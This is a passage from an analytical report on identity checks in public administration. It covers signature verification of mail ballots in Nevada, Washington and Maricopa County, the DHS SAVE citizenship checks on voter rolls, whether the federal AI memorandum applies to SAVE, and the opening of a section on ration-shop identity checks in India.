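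A draft bill before the California Legislature (2025) proposed that the State Auditor review random samples of signature comparisons after each election. Any official with an error rate of 5 percent or more would have to prepare a plan to fix the problem, whereas Nevada's statute attaches no consequence to a bad result. But 5 percent is a lenient limit for an automated system, since it would allow about 6,800 false acceptances at the volume Clark County's machine handled in 2020.

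Clark County's signature-matching software now accepts a smaller share of signatures than it did in 2020. A county spokeswoman told the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* that it typically accepts 20 to 25 percent (Hill, *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?*). Teams with members from both parties review the rest. The county has two machines, each able to process about 18,000 signatures an hour, and it encourages voters to send in updated signatures so that the software can match more of them.

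## Signature checks by people in Washington State and Maricopa County

To judge signature-matching software fairly, we need to know how well people do the same job. Washington State and Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, are useful for this because people compare nearly all of the signatures there. Washington lets counties use software approved by the Secretary of State, but Pierce County is the only one Herndon (2026) knows of that uses it, according to his UCLA political science dissertation, *The American Dilemma in Election Administration*. The statewide totals include Pierce County's ballots, so they reflect slightly more than human judgment alone. In Maricopa, people make every comparison under both the old and new procedures, which are described in Votebeat's *Arizona's Maricopa County reports higher rate of ballot rejections for mismatched signatures* (2025).

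### How Washington checks a signature

Most Washington voters vote by mail, and each signs a declaration on the return envelope under penalty of perjury. An election worker compares that signature with those in the voter's registration file, which usually come from a driver's licence. *Vet Voice Foundation v. Hobbs* (González, 2025), a state Supreme Court opinion, sets out the rules for this check. The worker must start by presuming that the signature is the voter's. Signatures may vary as long as the surname and handwriting are clearly the same, and only multiple, significant and obvious discrepancies justify questioning one. A worker with doubts can look more closely or ask a second examiner. If the doubts remain, the office may set the ballot aside and must then contact the voter.

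*Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* (Allard, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens after a signature is questioned. County staff can review the signature again before they notify the voter, and sometimes they accept it without any action by the voter. They can also resolve household swaps, in which people at one address sign each other's envelopes. Otherwise they send the voter a letter with a form to sign and return. If the signature is still in question on the day the county certifies the election, its canvassing board decides whether to count the ballot, sometimes on the staff's recommendation.

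Staff compare the signature on the form with the one on the envelope, so a voter whose signature varies a lot may fail twice. Newer rules improve on this by letting voters give the last four digits of their Social Security number or their driver's licence number instead, which doesn't depend on handwriting. Voters can also return a signed form by email or online. A 2024 law requires counties to contact voters by telephone, email and text message whenever possible.

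### Who loses votes in Washington

Allard, Wright and colleagues examined almost 24 million ballots from the primary and general elections of 2020 to 2024. Officials questioned 376,138 of them, or 1.6 percent, over a missing or mismatched signature. In the general elections, they questioned 197,371 ballots over a mismatch and ultimately rejected about 85,000. They counted the other 57 percent, so if those voters were who they said they were, the first reviewers were wrong about most of the signatures they questioned as mismatches.

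In November 2020, Washington officials questioned 1.45 percent of ballots over a signature mismatch, close to the 1.51 percent in Clark County, where software had accepted some of the signatures first. But Washington ultimately rejected about 0.6 percent of ballots, twice Clark County's share, because more of the Clark County voters whose ballots were questioned fixed the problem. *Vote-by-Mail Ballot Rejections in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) shows no steady improvement since. Officials rejected 0.8 percent of ballots over mismatches in the 2022 general election and 0.6 percent in 2024.

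The burden fell very unevenly. The table's first two columns cover missing and mismatched signatures in all ten elections, and the last covers only mismatches in the five general elections. The figures come from the 2025 report by Allard and colleagues, who estimated race from surnames and neighbourhoods.

| Group | Ballots questioned | Questioned ballots later accepted | Ballots finally rejected for a mismatch |
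|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–25 | 5.2% | 46.9% | 2.56% |
| Age 26–45 | 2.2% | 55.1% | 0.86% |
| Age 46–65 | 1.1% | 63.5% | 0.29% |
| Age 66 and over | 0.7% | 73.4% | 0.09% |
| Black | 1.8% | 51.5% | 0.79% |
| Hispanic | 2.2% | 50.7% | 0.96% |
| Asian | 2.0% | 48.6% | 0.94% |
| White | 1.5% | 60.1% | 0.50% |

The cure process worsens the unequal effects of the first signature comparison. Officials question the ballots of the youngest voters about seven times as often as those of the oldest, and a questioned ballot from a young voter is twice as likely to stay rejected. Officials question Hispanic voters' ballots about 1.5 times as often as White voters' ballots, and after the cure process, Hispanic voters are about 1.8 times as likely to have lost their vote over a signature. Most of that gap arises at the first comparison, so better notices alone would not close it.

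### Why an audit could agree with the decisions and not explain the gaps

Washington's State Auditor had found similar gaps in the 2020 election. According to González's opinion, counties rejected 2.68 percent of ballots from voters aged 18 to 21 under signature verification, compared with 0.38 percent from those aged 45 to 65. The rates were 2.49 percent for Black voters, 1.59 percent for Native American voters, 1.57 percent for Hispanic voters, 1.24 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander voters, and 0.63 percent for White voters. The auditor "overwhelmingly concurred" with the counties' decisions on individual ballots and found no evidence of bias in them, but could not explain the differences between groups.

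A case from Maricopa County shows how both findings could be true. Votebeat (2024) interviewed a voter named Kennedy, who had quickly scribbled his signature on an electronic pad when he registered. In November 2022, officials compared that scribble with the signature on his ballot envelope, were not convinced that the same person had written both, and rejected his ballot. He found out weeks later. An auditor who applied the same rule to the same two signatures might well have made the same mistake.

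This kind of audit measures whether reviewers apply the standard consistently. It can detect a careless reviewer, or one who rejects Hispanic voters' signatures over differences that the standard allows. But it can't detect mistakes the auditor would also make, such as those caused by a poor reference record or by a standard that suits some people's handwriting better than others'. It also provides little evidence about why some voters never answer a notice.

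Bias among reviewers could be too small for such an audit to detect. The gap between Hispanic and White voters in the table is about half a percentage point of all ballots. If auditors drew a random sample of all decisions and agreed with 99 percent of them, the other 1 percent could still account for the entire gap. Sampling only rejections would give auditors more rejections to examine, but they would miss cases where reviewers accepted equally poor signatures from White voters.

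Age probably explains much of the racial gap. In a hypothetical group of voters, 20 percent are 18 to 25, 45 percent are 26 to 45, 25 percent are 46 to 65 and 10 percent are older. In a second hypothetical group, the shares are 7, 28, 35 and 30 percent. If reviewers rejected voters' ballots at the table's rate for their age, whatever their race, they would reject 0.98 percent of the first group's ballots and 0.55 percent of the second's. That is close to the actual gap between Hispanic and White voters. Herndon, who studied rejections in California and Washington, also concluded that age largely drives the racial differences. This explanation doesn't make the result fair to young voters, who may have only one old or hasty signature on file.

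Age is a weaker explanation for the differences between counties. In Herndon's data on the general elections of 2019 to 2024, Yakima County rejected 0.09 percent of ballots from voters with White surnames for mismatched signatures, while nearby Grant County rejected 0.50 percent. Yakima's rate for voters with Hispanic surnames, 0.39 percent, was also lower than Grant's rate for voters with White surnames. Both counties apply the same state law, so the most likely explanation is that their staff interpret it differently or that one county's staff try harder to reach voters.

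### Do voters' names influence reviewers?

Herndon argues that reviewers' bias also contributes to the gap in rejections. Across Washington, counties rejected 1.03 percent of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames for mismatched signatures, which was 2.2 times the rate for voters with White surnames. For late ballots, the ratio was only 1.2. Reviewers have almost no discretion over lateness because it depends on dates. Herndon reasons that if inexperience with mail voting caused the gap in mismatches, it should have caused a similar gap in late ballots.

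This inference is shaky, because a voter's own characteristics can affect whether their signature matches much more than whether their ballot arrives on time. In the general elections that Allard and colleagues studied, the youngest voters were about three times as likely as the oldest to have a ballot rejected for lateness, but 28 times as likely to have one rejected for a mismatched signature. A younger group of voters would therefore show the pattern that Herndon attributes to bias, even if the reviewers were perfectly fair.

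Herndon's signature evaluation task tests for bias more directly. In October and November 2022, 1,797 Washington residents each judged 24 pairs of signatures, each shown below the voter's printed name. One signature in each pair was handwritten and the other was digital, like those from a licensing office. Nine pairs had Hispanic-sounding names and fifteen had White-sounding names. Volunteers of various backgrounds had signed names he assigned them at random. The same volunteer wrote both signatures in a pair, so every rejection was a false rejection.

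Participants accepted 55.0 percent of the pairs with Hispanic names and 60.5 percent of those with White names, a difference of 5.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 4.6 to 6.3). After Herndon weighted the sample to resemble Washington's electorate, the difference fell to 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.6).

These intervals make the result look more certain than it is. They allow for chance in who took part, but not for chance in which 24 pairs the participants saw. Random assignment prevents a systematic link between a name and the handwriting of the person who signs it, but with so few pairs, the nine Hispanic names may simply have gone to volunteers with less consistent signatures. Suppose that the acceptance rates of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between the averages of nine pairs and fifteen pairs would then have a standard error of

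15 × √(1/9 + 1/15) ≈ 6.3 points,

which is larger than the difference Herndon found. A stronger test would show the same illegible signatures to everyone and change only the printed name.

In Herndon's supplementary results, participants with more negative attitudes towards immigrants accepted fewer of the Hispanic-named pairs, but their attitudes made no significant difference to how they judged the White-named pairs. If the Hispanic-named pairs had only been harder to match, there would be no obvious reason for attitudes to immigrants to matter. Herndon reports that in a second online experiment, which used Black, Latino and White names, White participants who scored high on a measure of White ethnocentrism (favouritism towards their own group) were more likely to accept signatures with White names and reject the others. Together these results make some bias in reviewers plausible, but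 they don't show how much of it remains in an election office.

The participants rejected roughly four in ten genuine pairs, while Washington's election workers question between one and two ballots in a hundred. Herndon says the difference is partly because nobody told his participants to presume a signature valid, and nobody could overrule them. If he is right, a software vendor that compares its product with "people" should say what instructions the people had. The task included no forgeries, so it doesn't show how many either group would have caught.

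### Three-second checks in court

In November 2022, the Vet Voice Foundation, two other organisations and four voters sued to end signature verification in Washington. Their expert Linton Mohammed testified that a certified forensic examiner needs an hour to verify a simple signature and at least two to four hours for a complicated one. Election workers take three seconds for their first look, and Mohammed concluded that they would inevitably reject genuine ballots.

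Mark Songer, a forensic examiner who testified for the Secretary of State, said that election workers' signature checks are not comparable to forensic examiners' work. A forensic examiner gives scientific evidence in court, while an election worker only decides whether to refer a ballot to the cure process. Brett Bishop, who had trained election staff for the state, said that laypeople can learn to judge most signatures competently.

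Songer's answer is unconvincing because many questioned ballots are never successfully cured. Allard and colleagues found that only 49 percent of those in the 2024 general election eventually counted, the lowest share in the five general elections they studied. For the rest, a comparison by non-specialists was in effect the final decision. The plaintiffs Mari Matsumoto and Kaeleene Escalante Martinez said that they had tried to cure their ballots and that officials had rejected those attempts too. Julie Wise, King County's elections director and one of the defendants, also had her signature questioned and cured her ballot.

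The two sides also disputed what the check achieves. Michael Herron, the political scientist who had also been an expert witness in *Law v. Whitmer*, testified for Vet Voice. Based on convictions, he found only 40 potential cases of voter fraud in Washington in recent years, none of which involved the signature on a return envelope. Robert Stein, a political scientist who testified for the Secretary of State, replied that fraud might be rare because the check deters it. Convictions are a poor measure of fraud because they depend on whether prosecutors bring charges. Pierce County prosecuted several people over the 2020 election, most of whom had cast the ballot of a recently deceased spouse or relative, while King County's prosecutor declined to charge any of more than 100 people referred for suspected fraud over three elections.

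The plaintiffs pointed to Vermont, which apparently has no robust signature check and referred only seven potential cases to prosecutors out of 370,968 votes in 2020. This is some, but not strong, evidence against a large deterrent effect, because a state that doesn't compare signatures would also notice fewer forgeries.

Washington could learn more from its own cure process, in which a county contacts a voter about a questioned signature and the voter can confirm or disown it. A voter who disowns it before 8 p.m. on election day may get a replacement ballot. A count of disowned signatures would show how many apparent forgeries the reviewers catch, but not how many they miss or deter.

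According to the court, signature verification disqualified more than 170,000 of over 37 million ballots from 2016 to 2022. If nearly all of those ballots were genuine, and a forged vote is as bad as a lost one, the check would have had to stop or deter about 170,000 forged votes to prevent as much harm as it caused, or roughly one for every 220 ballots cast. If a forged vote is nine times as bad, the number falls to about 19,000. Neither side offered evidence that could establish how many forged votes the check stopped or deterred.

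The trial judge refused to decide for either side without more facts. The Supreme Court then decided for the state without a trial. It assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. But it accepted sworn statements from election officials that signature checks stop many invalid ballots, and did not require the state to prove with data that the checks prevent fraud. It also found serious drawbacks in the alternatives. For example, some voters have no identification, and many have no fingerprints on file or would not want to give them to the government.

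This reasoning depended on the cure process. González limited the holding to signature verification "at least when coupled with the increasingly expansive cure system", so a legislature that cut back the cures would weaken the law's defence. The opinion treats the opportunity to cure as the safeguard, but gives no cure rate and little other information about how often the safeguard works.

The plaintiffs had also brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written and is the hardest kind of case to win. The court observed that nothing in the statute's text requires anyone to reject a valid ballot. It left open the possibility of an as-applied challenge, which attacks how officials use a law in particular places or cases, and said that differences between counties or demographic groups might support one. A young voter in a strict county might have a better case than Vet Voice did, especially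 if she could show that the county rejected both her signature and her attempt to cure it.

### Maricopa County's two-party review

Arizona also requires officials to contact voters whose signatures look inconsistent. Voters have until three days after a local election, or five days after a federal one, to confirm by telephone, by text message or in person that they signed. Justin Heap, a Republican who had criticised Maricopa County's elections, became the county's recorder in January 2025 and changed how his office compares signatures.

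Under the previous recorder, Stephen Richer, one worker reviewed a batch of 250 to 500 ballots, rechecked the work and sent doubtful signatures to a supervisor. Under Heap, two workers from different parties now examine each signature together. They send doubtful ones to a supervisor, who can send them to a third level of review. Heap told the county's board of supervisors in 2025 that his office had checked the ballots dropped off on election day in 8.5 hours, compared with 48 hours in a 2024 primary. But a county elections official told Votebeat that the earlier work had taken a day.

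A second reviewer can make a check stricter or more lenient, depending on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer independently doubts 2 percent of genuine signatures. They will refer about 4 percent of genuine signatures to the supervisor if either reviewer can do so alone, but only 0.04 percent if both must agree. Reviewers who work side by side influence each other, so the second opinion adds less information than an independent one would.

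Supervisor Thomas Galvin, also a Republican, said rejections rose from roughly 1,800 in 2022 to 6,089 in November 2026, with similar turnout, according to Focal News' *Maricopa County Certifies Election After Record-Setting Count* (2026). About 1.5 million people voted in 2022, according to Phoenix New Times. The approximate rates in the table assume that 1.2 to 1.5 million ballots in each midterm came by mail.

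| November election | Recorder | Rejected over signatures | Per 100,000 ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Richer | about 1,800 | about 120–150 |
| 2024 | Richer | 7,220 | 396 |
| 2025 (local) | Heap | 5,903 | 838 |
| 2026 | Heap | 6,089 | about 400–510 |

If the counts use the same definition, most of the increase since 2022 came before Heap took office. Galvin's comparison with 2022 is therefore weak evidence that the two-party review is to blame. It is equally weak evidence that Heap's review catches bad signatures that earlier reviewers missed, because his predecessor's office rejected ballots at nearly the same rate in 2024. Votebeat's earlier investigation found that rejections had already tripled between 2020 and 2022, after Richer made the check stricter in response to false claims of fraud and pressure from his party.

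The 2025 election is the most worrying for Heap because the rejection rate was more than double that of 2024. Galvin calculated that the 2025 rate would have meant 15,269 rejections in the presidential election. In April 2026 he called the new process a "looming disaster" and said that officials had rejected valid ballots for arbitrary reasons (Kelety (2026), in *Arizona midterms begin with spotlight on largest county's controversial election system*). Heap and his staff replied that the 2025 election was entirely by mail, which brought in people who had not voted that way for years and had only one signature on file. The Arizona Daily Independent's *Maricopa County Supervisors Tell Recorder to Reject Less Ballots With Bad Signatures* put the number of new mail voters at 650,000. That figure almost certainly includes people who didn't return ballots, since only about 700,000 people returned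 one. But the explanation is reasonable, and the much lower rate in 2026 fits it.

Heap's main defence is that the signatures don't match. In a statement reprinted by the Arizona Globe, he said his staff "refuses to commit felonies" by approving signatures they can't verify. In November 2026 he said the higher rate showed the process was working and complained that no supervisor had come to look at the signatures. Supervisor Mark Stewart thought reviewers in 2022 might have let some bad signatures through. Heap did not attend the meeting at which the board certified the results, so Galvin could not question him about the increase (Buchanan, 2026, *Despite smooth midterms, Valley election leaders still can't get along*). The board could not legally withhold certification over the increase. Galvin said the county had "dodged a bullet" because the elections were not close, though one state House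 race was headed for a recount.

Neither man's figures include a cure rate. In 2025 the county misplaced 2,288 ballots and found them eight hours before the deadline for cures. Staff then contacted voters with doubtful signatures every three hours, and all but 16 of the ballots counted. Most of the signatures probably raised no doubts, so the 99 percent of ballots that counted is not a cure rate. The rejection rate was 0.7 percent, only slightly below the county's overall rate that year, and the difference could easily be chance.

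Since 2026, Arizona voters have also been able to avoid the signature comparison by showing identification when they drop off a mail ballot. On election day that November, more than 75,000 did so, about a quarter of those who dropped off a mail ballot (Hupka (2026), in *Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?*). This protects them from having a valid signature rejected, but it doesn't help people who can't get to a polling place or have no identification.

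### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Heap and Galvin could both be right. The 6,089 signatures may look different from the ones on file, as Heap says, and most may still have been written by the voters, as Galvin fears. Supervisors who looked at the signatures would learn only whether they match.

The county should first publish how many signatures reviewers questioned in each election and how many voters cured their ballots. If reviewers questioned far more signatures in 2026 than in 2022, the check became stricter or the signatures got worse. If they questioned about the same number, the problem is that fewer voters cured their ballots, and the two-party review contributed little to it.

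If the county has kept envelopes from several elections, trained examiners could compare them without knowing the year, the voter's name or the original decision. This would help show whether the check became stricter or the signatures got worse. The county could also contact a random sample of the voters it rejected and ask them to prove their identity and say whether they signed. If 380 out of 400 confirmed their signatures, we could be fairly confident that at least 5,600 of the 6,089 rejections were false. People who don't reply would make the estimate less certain, but even a range would be better than the present argument.

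California's Assembly Bill 25, which would have the State Auditor review samples of signature comparisons, might not produce this evidence. If auditors looked only at the signatures, their review would have the same limits as Washington's audit. The proposed 5 percent limit on errors would also be far too loose if it applied to all comparisons. Maricopa County rejected 0.84 percent of ballots in 2025, so it would have met that limit even if every rejection had been wrong.

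## Citizenship checks on voter rolls with the SAVE database

A voter who fails a citizenship check can lose her registration, rather than the single ballot she would lose by failing a signature check. Many American states now run citizenship checks with SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), an online service of the US Department of Homeland Security. In Maricopa County, where people were already divided over signature checks, officials reported 137 non-citizens on the voter rolls. The reliability of such a figure depends on where SAVE gets its information and what officials do after it flags someone.

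### What SAVE was built for

Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check the immigration status of non-citizens who applied for public benefits. For almost four decades, agencies generally looked up one person at a time, using a Homeland Security identifier such as an alien registration number, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). SAVE searched mainly the department's immigration records, so it could not normally confirm the citizenship of someone born in the United States. States have been able to check voters this way since 2005, but election offices rarely did because they had to pay for each query and seldom had the identifiers, according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026).

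In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give election officials a way to check the citizenship of registered voters. Two months later, the department linked SAVE to Social Security Administration records, which cover most Americans. Election offices could now search by Social Security number and upload thousands of names at once, for free. The department's formal public notice of the change, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, appeared only at the end of October. By then, states had submitted more than 46 million queries about voters.

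### From the voter roll to a response

The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), together with the opinion by Judge Sparkle Sooknanan that it reprints, describes what happens to a voter's record:

1. The election office fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, plus an immigration number if it has one, and uploads the file.
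2. Homeland Security forwards the data to the Social Security Administration. That agency's system returns "true" or "false" for the number, the name and the date of birth, along with a citizenship code and indicators of foreign birth and death.
3. If the Social Security record lists the voter as a living citizen, the office receives that result and the check is over.
4. If the record suggests a non-citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. If they don't confirm citizenship either, an analyst reviews the case.
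5. If no immigration number is available, the automated search ends. The office receives a message asking it to resubmit the case with more information.
6. When SAVE does not confirm citizenship, the department's standard agreement directs the office to ask the voter for proof.

SAVE matches records using rules that people wrote in advance. It does not use machine learning, and it has no similarity score with an adjustable threshold. The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) describes it as a generally accurate tool for querying other databases, but one liable to repeat any wrong or outdated information in them.

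The analyst's review in the fourth step is a safeguard, but it doesn't protect every voter. Election offices rarely have voters' immigration numbers, so a voter may get this review only if the Social Security Administration has hers on file.

### Outdated citizenship records

Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. The Social Security Administration correctly records them as non-citizens at the time, and they don't have to report that they have since naturalised until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. SAVE can therefore match a person's name and date of birth correctly and still return the wrong citizenship status.

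Homeland Security staff wrote in internal privacy reviews in 2025 that inaccurate Social Security data could cause "incomplete or false results". The Social Security Administration cautioned that others using its citizenship data for new purposes might find that it was not current. Homeland Security's immigration records should show many of the naturalisations missing from Social Security data, but SAVE needs an immigration number to search them.

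A voter who knows about the problem may still be unable to prevent it. One naturalised citizen in Virginia, whom the D.C. Circuit calls J. Doe 6, tried but failed to correct their Social Security record before the November 2025 elections.

### How base rates affect the flags

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 registered voters, of whom 100 are non-citizens, and a check that flags all 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the 999,900 citizens, the number of false flags is

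0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000.

The check is right about 99.9 percent of voters, yet about 91 percent of the people it flags are citizens.

SAVE seems to do much better than this. By the Department of Justice's count, it had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states by the summer of 2026 and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential non-citizens. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports that a Bipartisan Policy Center study of four jurisdictions, which Friedman and Orey worked on, found that 22 percent of the people flagged were citizens. That figure is a share of the people flagged, although *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes it as at least one in five American voters. If the 22 percent held nationally, about 6,300 of the 28,635 would be citizens, and SAVE would have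 wrongly flagged roughly one citizen in 10,000.

The four jurisdictions may not be typical, though, and 22 percent is a minimum because it includes only the citizens whom somebody identified. The share also depends on how many non-citizens are on the rolls. Utah checked more than 2 million voter records in April 2026 and found 27 non-citizens and 25 likely ones, or about 26 per million. At that rate, a check that wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000 would flag about 100 citizens for every 26 non-citizens, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

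### What states found

Texas ran its 18 million registered voters through SAVE in the autumn of 2025, according to Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). The state listed 2,724 people as potential non-citizens. Votebeat asked 24 counties about the list, and the officials who replied had already identified at least 33 citizens on it. At least 218 people on the list had registered through the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences and should have had proof of their citizenship on file.

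Travis County, which includes Austin, first found that 26 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. It later found that the Department of Public Safety had previously verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97, or two-thirds, according to The Washington Times (2026). The number of known errors grew because someone checked another set of records, which the state could have done before anyone wrote to a voter.

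Some announced totals included people who weren't voters. Homeland Security said in July 2026 that it had found about 2,500 non-citizen voters in Georgia. According to the secretary of state's office, most of them had applied to register but were still "pending" and had never been on the rolls (Groves, 2026, *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*).

Maricopa's list of 137 may also include citizens. If 22 percent of them were citizens, as in the four jurisdictions, about 30 would be on the list by mistake. Even if all 137 were non-citizens, they would be a tiny share of a roll with more than two million names. To settle the doubts about the count, the county would need to say how many it had confirmed from naturalisation records or the voters' own answers, and how many had not replied.

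Few flags seem to have led to prosecutions. Florida investigated more than 835 people using SAVE and other records, found 198 likely non-citizens and referred 170 to law enforcement, according to PolitiFact. In Minnesota, federal prosecutors looking for illegal votes by non-citizens subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution. The office's second-in-command called the process "dysfunctional", according to *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026). Few prosecutions don't prove that the people who weren't prosecuted were citizens, since a non-citizen may have registered by mistake or never voted.

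Voters who are wrongly flagged may face criminal investigation as well as the loss of their registration. A federal official said at a conference that Homeland Security considers flagged voters for such investigations, The Texas Tribune reported. Senator Padilla's office (2026) sent California's attorney general a whistleblower's allegations about a related federal review of "unlawful voters". Officers allegedly had to investigate 40 people a day, about 12 minutes each, and accept the data as accurate. If this is true, a person examined each case but had little chance of finding errors in the underlying record.

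### Who has to prove citizenship

Texas sent flagged voters a notice giving them 30 days to prove their citizenship. They stayed registered during that time, but the state cancelled the registrations of those who didn't send documents by the deadline. Sooknanan's opinion describes four flagged members of the League of Women Voters, all naturalised citizens. Two proved their citizenship in time. The other two, Anthony Nel and a woman called B. Doe, lost their registrations. B. Doe did not know about the cancellation when it happened and had to telephone several officials to find out the reason. Nel told NPR that he had been voting for almost ten years (*Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, 2025).

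Missouri was harsher in that the office of its secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, told local clerks to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had verified SAVE's findings. When reporters asked whether this was a problem, Hoskins said it was a "good point".

In August 2024, before the SAVE overhaul, Alabama removed more than 3,000 supposed non-citizens from its voter rolls. A judge ordered the state to stop after thousands of them turned out to be citizens, according to OPB (2025).

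These procedures differ mainly in what happens while the facts are uncertain. In the rule for weighing false rejections against false acceptances, p is here the probability that a flagged voter is a citizen. At p = 0.22, blocking the voter immediately makes sense only if wrongly blocking a citizen is less than about 3.5 times as bad as leaving a non-citizen on the rolls. At Travis County's figure of 0.67, wrongly blocking a citizen would have to be less than half as bad. Few people who care about voting rights would accept either ratio, especially when the next election is months away and officials have time to check.

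The burden of proof also affects what officials can conclude when a voter doesn't reply. In Texas, when a database entry failed to confirm a voter's citizenship, the voter had to prove it. Someone who didn't reply might be a non-citizen with no proof to send, or a citizen whose letter went to an old address. A cancellation after 30 days therefore doesn't establish that the voter was a non-citizen, and officials who count every cancellation as a confirmed non-citizen will overstate SAVE's accuracy.

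Asking for proof can be reasonable, since most naturalised citizens have a certificate or a passport, which is much better evidence than a second signed statement of citizenship. But the state is often better placed to look for evidence first. Before writing to anyone, it can check its own licensing files and ask Homeland Security for a naturalisation record. It can then bear the burden of showing that a registered voter is probably not a citizen. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) recommended a milder safeguard, letting voters affirm their citizenship before removal. This would protect citizens who lack documents, but it would also let through non-citizens willing to lie and would not help people who never see the letter.

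A voter who successfully contests the result of a citizenship check may have to do so again, because her state can restore her registration but can't correct her Social Security record. The Social Security Administration can correct the record, but it doesn't run the voter rolls.

### The case for the checks

Supporters point out that only citizens may vote in federal elections and that federal law requires states to keep their voter lists accurate. Before 2025, most election offices had no practical way to compare those lists with federal citizenship records. The Department of Justice argues that losing the new system would make ineligible voters harder to find and weaken public confidence in elections. *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens* (Lucas, 2026) reported that at least seven states had identified non-citizens on their rolls that year.

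The checks also benefit citizens, since SAVE confirmed the citizenship of some 65 million people without requiring documents from them. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) argues that accurate data could remove the need for laws that make people show citizenship papers. If the alternative is to demand a passport or birth certificate from everyone who registers, sending letters to one voter in 2,300 is far less burdensome.

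An advocate named Jenks told The Washington Times that no other government programme she knew of worked as efficiently as SAVE and E-Verify, a related system for checking new employees. The government says that E-Verify wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 people. That is a good record for job checks, but the same error rate on a roll of a million citizens could wrongly flag nearly 2,000 of them.

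Richer (2026), the former Maricopa recorder, takes a calmer view than either side in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*. He expects no profound effect on elections and perhaps "a small win" for the voter rolls. Critics worry more about misuse, which Singh (2026) warns in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* could disenfranchise Americans and erode trust in elections. News From The States (2026) reports in *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* that by late September 2026, the search had not led to purges large enough to matter much in the elections.

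The Bipartisan Policy Center concludes that SAVE is useful as a first screen but performs poorly as the sole test of citizenship, which seems about right. Its supporters mostly defend it as a screen, and the department says that SAVE never definitively labels anyone a non-citizen. But Texas sent B. Doe a notice saying that SAVE records showed she was not a US citizen, when SAVE had only failed to confirm her citizenship.

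### The lawsuit over the 2025 changes

The League of Women Voters and a privacy group sued in September 2025. Judge Sooknanan at first declined to suspend the new system because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. By June 2026, Texas had cancelled citizens' registrations, and she ruled for the plaintiffs. She held that the agencies had acted arbitrarily and had violated the Social Security Act's confidentiality rules and the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies share personal records. Her order set the new system aside nationwide.

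The government replied that any harm to voters came from the states, which decide whom to remove. Texas said that it never cancelled a registration based on a SAVE response alone. The D.C. Circuit rejected the government's argument on September 4, reasoning that states wanted the checks to inform their decisions. The court voted two to one against reviving the system during the appeal, partly because the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act too late.

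Three weeks later, the Supreme Court temporarily revived it. The majority said Sooknanan's order interfered with individual citizenship inquiries before the midterms, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

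Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, which gives wrongly removed voters time to get back on the rolls. The government maintains that this limit doesn't protect non-citizens, because they were never properly registered. Appeals courts disagree, and the Supreme Court has taken up the question. Under the government's reading, officials would have to know who is a non-citizen before they could tell whether the limit applies, and they can't determine that from a SAVE flag.

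### Does the federal AI memorandum apply?

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21, a memorandum on how federal agencies may use AI. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services, even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, and train their operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver.

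The effect of a SAVE response on a voter could well be serious enough to qualify under the memorandum. But its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The matching described in the court record works that way, so SAVE's citizenship matching is probably not covered. If Homeland Security added a trained model to decide which records belong to the same person, that part could be covered. Even then, the memorandum would bind only federal agencies, so it would not give a Texas voter more than 30 days or stop a Missouri clerk from turning a voter away.

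Older law fits this kind of system better. The Privacy Act requires federal agencies to keep records accurate and current enough to be fair to the people they describe, and Congress added rules for computer matching in 1988. The plaintiffs also argued that SAVE violated the accuracy requirement, but Sooknanan had already found enough other violations to rule for them and did not decide that claim.

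## Fingerprint and face checks for food rations in India

A failed identity check at a ration shop in India takes effect immediately, and the person may go home without the month's grain. By contrast, a Texas voter whom SAVE wrongly flagged had 30 days to prove her citizenship.

### How a household gets its grain

India's National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles up to 813.5 million people to subsidised grain, which the government currently gives away free. State governments choose the households and issue each one a ration card. Each month, most households are entitled to 5 kilograms per person, and the poorest to 35 kilograms per household. Someone from the household collects the grain at a fair price shop, whose dealer gets it from the government and earns a small commission. A dishonest dealer can sell some of the grain on the open market and hide the theft by recording sales to people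 who never came, or by giving real customers less than he records.

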